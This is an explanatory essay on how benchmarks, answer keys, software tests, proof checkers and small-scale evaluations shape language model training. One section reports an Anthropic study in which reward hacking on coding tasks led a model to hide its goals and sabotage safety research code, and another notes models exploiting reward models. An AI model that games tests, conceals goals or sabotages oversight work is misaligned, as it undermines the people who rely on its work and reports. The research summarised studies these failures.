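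The models of 2025 gained far less by guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39 per cent, but hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model got wrong instead of declining, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 per cent of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39 per cent. An accuracy ranking would not show this difference. If each wrong answer cancelled a right one, GPT-5 would have scored higher by declining every question.

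### Whether developers respond

A single benchmark that penalizes wrong answers may change little if most others reward guessing. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Kalai and colleagues quote, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". A developer can also accept a poor result on one such benchmark in return for higher scores on others.

AA-Omniscience has more influence than a stand-alone test would because it is one of nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' headline ranking, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company has also begun to change existing tests, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Another of its rankings uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work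 meets every criterion of the rubric.

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a best net score of 13 soon after the test appeared in November 2025. A year later, the best was 67. Much of this progress came from greater knowledge, which reduces errors whether or not a model learns when to decline. But Anthropic's models have also become less likely to guess. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 per cent and a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73 per cent. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 was 57 per cent. The questions changed between these two results, but the new set is harder for most models, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

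These figures don't show whether the benchmark caused the change. Anthropic may have wanted fewer false answers for the benefit of its customers. The gap between 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and about 57 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 also suggests that developers have not responded to the same public test with the same policy on guessing.

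## Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers

Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, but as a reward it has also produced large gains in mathematics and programming. A program does the grading by comparing an answer with a key, running code against tests, or verifying every step of a formal proof. These checks meet most of the conditions in Wei's rule because they are fast, need little computation, and give results that don't depend on an answer's length or confident tone. They vary much more in how closely their grades match the true quality of the answer.

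### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from an answer key

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to teach a model to reason. The company started with a model that had only been pretrained and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, because the researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared mathematical answers with the answer key and ran code against test cases. The model received one reward for passing these checks and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

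DeepSeek used the familiar method of subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, but it also divided the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Here is an invented group of four for the question of how many positive divisors 36 has (the answer is nine), with one point for each reward:

| Answer | Correct | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
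| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, with reasoning outside the markers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training therefore makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and doesn't push the middle two either way. Once every answer has the right format, their scores differ only by correctness. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are right, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a strong effect. The model learns nothing from a question it always solves or always fails.

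The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both of these higher scores are well above the average for human competitors. Training took 10,400 steps, during which the model produced more than five million answers. Although the reward did not favour long answers or rechecking, the model began to write longer answers, recheck its steps and try other approaches.

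The reward also didn't measure how readable the reasoning was, and it was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. It still needed reward models for requests with no answer key, such as writing. In the last stage of training, it used preference rewards from these models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

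That contrast fits Gao and colleagues' finding that optimising a learned reward helps only up to a point, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The AIME gain is measured from the model's own starting point, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would have done on the same questions if it had been trained with a reward model.

### Software tests that reject correct programs

An answer key for arithmetic is nearly perfect, but software tests are harder to write because the same bug can have many good fixes. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests used to check its fix. The fix passes only if it makes the tests for that bug succeed without breaking tests that already worked.

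In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the tests.

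It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. In one task, they imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for something the task had not asked for. One set covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.
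- The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every other task and failed these would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the best model's score.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, each could reproduce details of the original fix or of the task's text, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access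 to the solutions and could have given hints in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

High scores had therefore come to depend partly on whether a model had seen the answers. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which its checks found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

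In training, a test that rejects good work mostly wastes effort. Suppose a model writes four correct fixes, but the tests require a function name that nobody gave it. If none uses the name, all get zero and the model learns nothing. If one uses it by luck, training reinforces that fix and discourages the other three, which are just as good.

### Software tests that accept wrong programs

OpenAI's audit looked at tasks that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding wrong programs that pass. Jiawei Liu and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), looked for such programs by expanding the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, about 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and exposed 345 faulty fixes that had passed the original tests.

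This kind of error does more harm in training. Suppose two of four programs pass a set of tests for sorting lists, but one of those two crashes on an empty list, which the tests don't include. Both get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the faulty program as strongly as the correct one. A model can even pass some tests without attempting the task, and cheating is then the quickest way to get a high reward.

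In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about dishonest ways to pass tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be passed by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and it reasoned about concealing its goals. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

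The researchers suggest that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating strengthened the rest. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The last measure reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. The instruction apparently broke the association between cheating and other misconduct. It did not fix the metric, since the programs were still no good.

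Anthropic chose exploitable tasks and supplied the knowledge needed to exploit them, so the study shows that a bad test can do this kind of damage but does not measure how often it does.

### Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

If the quality of a reward determines what a model learns, a meaningless reward should teach it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an exception that is the most direct challenge to the argument that better metrics make better models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems with the group method that DeepSeek had used. They then replaced the correct answer key with worse and worse substitutes, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much accuracy rose on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

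| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gave the model no information about the problems, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from a correct answer key. The wrong answers were ones the model tended to give, so rewarding them at least favoured plausible-looking work.

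Other families of models behaved differently:

- General-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which had no special training in mathematics, also improved clearly with most of the substitute rewards, including the wrong answers.
- OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers.
- Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with the meaningless rewards.

A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have reported a large gain from a worthless reward. Shao and colleagues warn that many papers relied mainly or entirely on Qwen, and they found that two recently proposed training methods worked well on Qwen but often failed on the other models.

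The researchers' first clue to the cause was a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its working in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 per cent or more.

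These figures imply a starting accuracy of 49.4 per cent. If the share of answers with code rose to 90 per cent, and answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would rise by about 8 points to 57.6 per cent. If every answer used code, it would rise by 11.5 points. On this rough estimate, more frequent use of code explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless answers with code also became more accurate.

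### Why a coin toss could help

A random reward should raise each answer's probability as often as it lowers it. In the paper's February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already does often. For Qwen, this included code reasoning, which happened to help. A model whose most frequent behaviours are less useful would gain nothing. The argument resembles the one about translation systems that improved with a constant reward.

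Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give another explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test. They showed models the first 60 per cent of each problem and let them continue. They repeated this with LiveMathBench, using problems released after the models:

| Model | Test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
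| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen must have memorised much of MATH-500, because nobody can work out the missing 40 per cent of a problem so reliably. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems generated by a program, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved it. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its mathematical ability. Long sums are a different task from competition problems, so the experiment can't exclude every other explanation. But Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on the AIME. On the 2024 questions, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models' training data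 ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying particular layers that are involved when training on meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

Part of the gain may also have come from a low starting score. Qwen's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is presented, and Wu and colleagues found that the standard conversational layout sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to the level it reached without that layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without training.

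The question remains open. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to act as a useful learning signal under random rewards. They found that it makes the model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't guarantee improvement. They also saw gains from random rewards in models from the Llama and QwQ families, and concluded that memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. Their results may differ from earlier ones partly because their experiments included distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

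The dispute weakens the case for better metrics in one respect. A higher benchmark score after training is poor evidence that the reward was informative, because random rewards might have raised the score nearly as much. Researchers can test this by including a run with random rewards, as a drug trial includes a placebo. In the MATH-500 experiment, training with the correct answer key raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training with random rewards. Random rewards looked effective mainly where the benchmark was itself a bad metric. On problems that the model could not have memorised, the correct key did much better than the substitutes, as the case for better metrics predicts.

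### What a proof checker guarantees

An answer key checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for faulty reasoning that reaches the right one, whereas a proof checker examines every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the checker most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language in which people write both theorems and proofs. Its main library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

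Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be an everyday metric. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. By November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company could formalise the proof in 30 hours.

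If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A flawed proof can't pass because it is fluently written, has a famous author or hides a gap behind "clearly". This guarantee depends on Lean's own code being correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions a bug in the part of Lean that has to be trusted, but rejects the conclusion that checked proofs tell us little as a result.

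A larger gap lies between the formal statement and what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof because the statement is false.

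A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version covered only the case where a and b are equal. It would then follow from the nth root of 2 not being a fraction, which takes a few lines to prove, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. If a developer rewarded a model whenever Lean accepted its proof, and let the model write the statement too, the model could raise its score by proving something easier than the question. People therefore need to settle on the statement before training starts, or check it afterwards.

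For a simple theorem, an expert can do this in a minute. Other theorems take longer because their statements depend on long chains of definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, because an incorrect definition would probably have made the theorem false.

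Someone also has to run the check, because publishing Lean code does not show that Lean has accepted it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer soon ran out of memory. The author would not vouch for the proof until the code compiled on a machine that Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

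On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised in the same document to add more Lean proofs over time. A note in the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

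The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Xena confirms that none of the three had been formalised.

The withdrawal counts are only weak evidence that Lean helped. None of the roughly 325 papers with code were withdrawn, compared with three of the roughly 397 without, but all three withdrawals came from one mistake. If formalisation made no difference, a single mistake would still have had a 55 per cent chance of starting in a paper without code. Lean's step-by-step checking is a better reason to trust it here. If a wrong sign invalidates an argument, at least one step doesn't follow from those before it, and Lean would reject the proof at that step.

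That protection covers only what the code states. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, proves Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement but not the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suspects that the company published some formalisations before they were finished. A reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems.

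## Choosing pretraining data and methods with small-scale evaluations

Metrics affect a language model even before it is trained, because developers use them to choose its pretraining data. Pretraining a large model on each of 25 collections of text would be too expensive, so developers pretrain a small model on each, score the small models on benchmarks, and train the large model on the collection that scored best. A noisy metric can do harm here even if nothing exploits it. If chance puts the wrong collection first, the developer spends the whole budget on worse data and probably never finds out, because nobody trains a large model on the better collection for comparison.

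### How often small models pick the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this goes wrong by training the larger models too. They prepared 25 text collections from public sources, with different mixtures, filters and ways of removing duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, ranging from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used three random seeds per size. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the text. The project produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

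They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, the right choice was the collection whose billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models' results lead to the right choice, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80 per cent. Each took about 2 per cent of the computing power needed to train a billion-parameter model, because it also trained on proportionally less text. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extrapolating to larger models. In principle, this can show that one collection will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't. But none of the eight gave better decisions than a single-size ranking that used the same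 computing power.

Decision accuracy counts every mistake the same, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal collections does little harm, so an error rate of 20 per cent may be less serious than it sounds. But a billion parameters is still small, and a developer who wants to predict the performance of a model hundreds of times larger has to extrapolate much further.

The computing power needed to produce useful rankings varied greatly between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models that used about 100,000 times less computing power than the billion-parameter target models gave consistently useful rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained copies of the target models ranked the options better than a trivial guess.

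The choice of metric also mattered. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5 per cent and a wrong one 40 per cent. Better data might raise the 5 to 10 per cent, but accuracy would stay at zero because the wrong answer would still be more probable. Measuring the probability of the right answer would reveal the improvement. With such probabilities as the metric, comparisons between models that used 0.01 per cent of the target's computing power identified the better data over 80 per cent of the time on several benchmarks, including two sets of programming problems that the small models could hardly solve. But once the small models reached about a tenth of the target's computing power, accuracy tended to become the better guide.

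### Signal, noise and a choice between two mixtures

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks can support such decisions. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across a set of models of similar size;

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run.

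If 25 models score between 36 and 44 per cent with an average of 40, the signal is 8/40, or 0.2. If the last checkpoints of a typical run have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the noise is 0.4/40, or 0.01, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks.

A standard deviation of 0.4 points is realistic. Heineman and colleagues saw the accuracy of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, vary over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. For bell-curve noise, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4. Here are invented scores of that kind for the last five checkpoints of two small models, each trained on a different data mixture:

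| Mixture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Final | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.1 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| B | 40.9 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 |

A developer who looks only at the final checkpoints will choose A, which leads by 0.6 points, but B leads by 0.3 points on the averages. If B is better by 0.3 points and the checkpoints vary independently, a developer who compares one checkpoint from each run will pick the wrong mixture 30 per cent of the time. Comparing averages of five checkpoints reduces this to 12 per cent.

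Averaging checkpoints can't remove the differences between runs caused by the random seed. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 points for some text collections. If it is 1 point in this example, the developer picks the wrong mixture about 42 per cent of the time, with or without averaging. The developer would need nearly 40 runs of each mixture to reduce that to 10 per cent.

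Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project for training a chatbot, keeps a table of the fastest ways to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a combined score from 22 evaluations. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy ran one record-setting command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Four runs scored above GPT-2 and three scored below it. The average was 0.2571, but with that much variation between runs, a lead of 0.0006 could easily be luck.

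### Making a benchmark more reliable

Heineman and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to discard the noisiest parts of a benchmark. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and keeping six subtasks of AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, raised it by 5. Part of a benchmark can therefore be better than the whole. The researchers suspected that the noisy subjects had more faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5 per cent of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the worst ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence.

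Averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. On most single benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and on a few it fell slightly.

The largest gains came from a different score, bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes).

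A plain English letter takes up one byte. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/32, the score is 5 bits over 5 bytes, or 1. If the probability rises to 1/16, the score falls to 0.8, and lower is better. Like perplexity, it measures how well the model predicts a text, but dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of text collections in the same order as models with a billion:

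| Benchmark | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP | Programming | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The figures for mathematics are less impressive than they look, because Heineman and colleagues' formula ranks the small and large models by the same score. The 90 per cent for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. A developer wants to know which data will produce a model that solves more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly and found that the probability small models gave to correct mathematics answers predicted the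 larger models' accuracy hardly better than chance. The same measure predicted over 80 per cent of decisions only when they also scored the larger models by probability.

One possible reason is that billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. If so, bits per byte may predict the accuracy of much larger models well, but neither study tested this by training such models on the competing datasets.

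### A metric for long texts that became a loss

Averaging over a whole text can also obscure how well a model does at the ability a developer cares about. Developers have often cited low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model can use them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood them, although perplexity on short texts is a good guide to performance on short tasks.

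Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the failure to averaging over all words. They used LongEval, a test that asks a model for a number on one line of a very long list. Most words of the expected answer restate the question, and only the number depends on the distant line. Perplexity on the number correlated with accuracy, while perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it.

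In ordinary documents nobody has marked the tokens that matter. Fang and colleagues find them by having a strong model predict every token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. They call a token a key token if

log P(token | all text) − log P(token | recent text) > 2, and

log P(token | all text) > −2.

The first condition means that the distant text makes the token over 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability above 13.5 per cent, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict anyway. Here are three invented cases:

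| Token | Probability from recent text | Probability from all text | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surname of someone introduced 20,000 tokens earlier | 2% | 60% | Yes |
| "of" after "because" | 50% | 50% | No, the distant text doesn't help |
| An unusual adjective | 0.01% | 1% | No, it is still hard to predict |

The two conditions together identified the right tokens with 98.2 per cent accuracy on LongEval, where those tokens are known. In a collection of government reports, fewer than a tenth of the tokens met even the first condition, so ordinary perplexity mostly measures how well a model predicts tokens that fail it.

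LongPPL is perplexity on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed it for a range of models on 50 government reports and compared it with three long-context benchmarks. Since a lower perplexity should go with a higher benchmark score, a perfect metric would have a correlation of −1:

| Metric | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
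| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The model that picks the key tokens doesn't have to be large. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters worked about as well as Qwen2 with 72 billion, but letting each model pick its own key tokens did not work. LongPPL is also specialised. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found it a worse guide than ordinary perplexity on short chains of reasoning, with correlations of about 0.6 compared with 0.82.

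Fang and colleagues then turned the idea into a loss called LongCE. It multiplies each token's usual loss by

P(token | all text) / P(token | recent text),

up to a maximum of 5. The model in training computes these weights itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, with inputs of 32,000 tokens:

| Loss | Steps | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 26.9 | 24 | 42.7 |
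| LongCE | 100 | 27.2 | 46 | 48.3 |
| LongCE | 200 | 28.2 | 46 | 49.7 |

A LongCE step takes about 80 per cent more computation because the model has to predict each token twice. The run in the middle row therefore used slightly less computation than the one in the top row, and it still did better on all three tests. In other settings the gains were often smaller. After 200 steps on scientific papers, the LongEval score rose only from 14 to 16. Every LongEval score in the paper is an even number, which suggests that the test has 50 questions, so that gain may be just one more correct answer.

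The loss uses the graded weights from the middle row of the correlation table. These weights made a poor metric but a useful loss, probably because a loss only has to direct more of the learning towards the right tokens, while a metric has to rank finished models.

The weighting has a theoretical drawback because it makes the loss an improper scoring rule. Suppose the next word is a character's name with probability 60 per cent and "she" with probability 40 per cent, but based on the recent text alone the probabilities would be 20 and 80 per cent. A model that predicts all these probabilities correctly gives the name a weight of 3 (60/20) and "she" a weight of 0.5 (40/80). With those weights fixed, the loss is lowest when the model gives the name 90 per cent, so training pushes it towards overconfidence. Fang and colleagues found no damage to performance on tasks of normal length, but they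 trained for only 200 steps, and longer training could have a larger effect.

### Training on the benchmark's own task

Even a benchmark with little noise can lead researchers to choose the wrong data, because it tests a format as well as a skill. Each MMLU question comes with four possible answers, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. A text collection full of multiple-choice questions can teach a model this format without teaching it more facts, and that collection will then look like the better one.

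In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of what the tests will be like. They don't regard it as cheating, unlike training on the test questions. Their definition includes choosing pretraining data by benchmark scores, so using small-scale experiments to pick data is a mild form of it.

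To measure the effect, they compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and compared the models again. As a check, they took only the older models, fine-tuned a copy of each, and compared the copies with the originals. The table gives the average lead in percentage points, allowing for how much computing power went into pretraining:

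| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies over original older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning the older models thus reproduced the newer models' advantage, and equal preparation removed it. The format seems to be a large part of the explanation. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual procedure compares the probabilities of the possible answers without showing them as a list, and newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both versions. (Magnusson and colleagues used the version without lettered options, which makes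 their comparison of text collections less vulnerable to this problem.)

The newer models' scores reflected a real advantage, since a model that can already solve school mathematics problems is more useful than one that needs 600,000 examples first. But the scores were misleading about why the newer models did better. A developer who copied their architecture or general web text but left out the practice questions might have gained almost nothing.

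In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time without this fine-tuning and about 88 per cent of the time with it. Perplexity also became a good guide to task performance. For models that had only been pretrained, even perplexity measured before the fine-tuning predicted their performance after it.

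That evidence supports using a smooth score such as bits per byte to choose pretraining data if the developer plans to train the model further. It is less useful for choosing a finished model, since fine-tuning can erase differences that users would notice. The correction also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, none with more than 14 billion parameters.

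### AI agents that search for a lower loss

By 2026, AI agents could run small-scale experiments without a person choosing each one. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), published in March, is a simple example. An agent edits the file that defines a small language model and its training, trains the model for five minutes, and measures bits per byte on validation text, which the model doesn't train on. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It can do this about 100 times overnight. To prevent the most obvious way to cheat, the evaluation code is in a separate file that the agent is told not to modify.

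The agent can still keep changes that scored better only by chance. If it tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each score varies randomly around the same value, it will keep about four of them on average. In one early run, the agent kept a change of random seed from 42 to 137, which improved the score but not the training method. The same seed didn't help in a later session.

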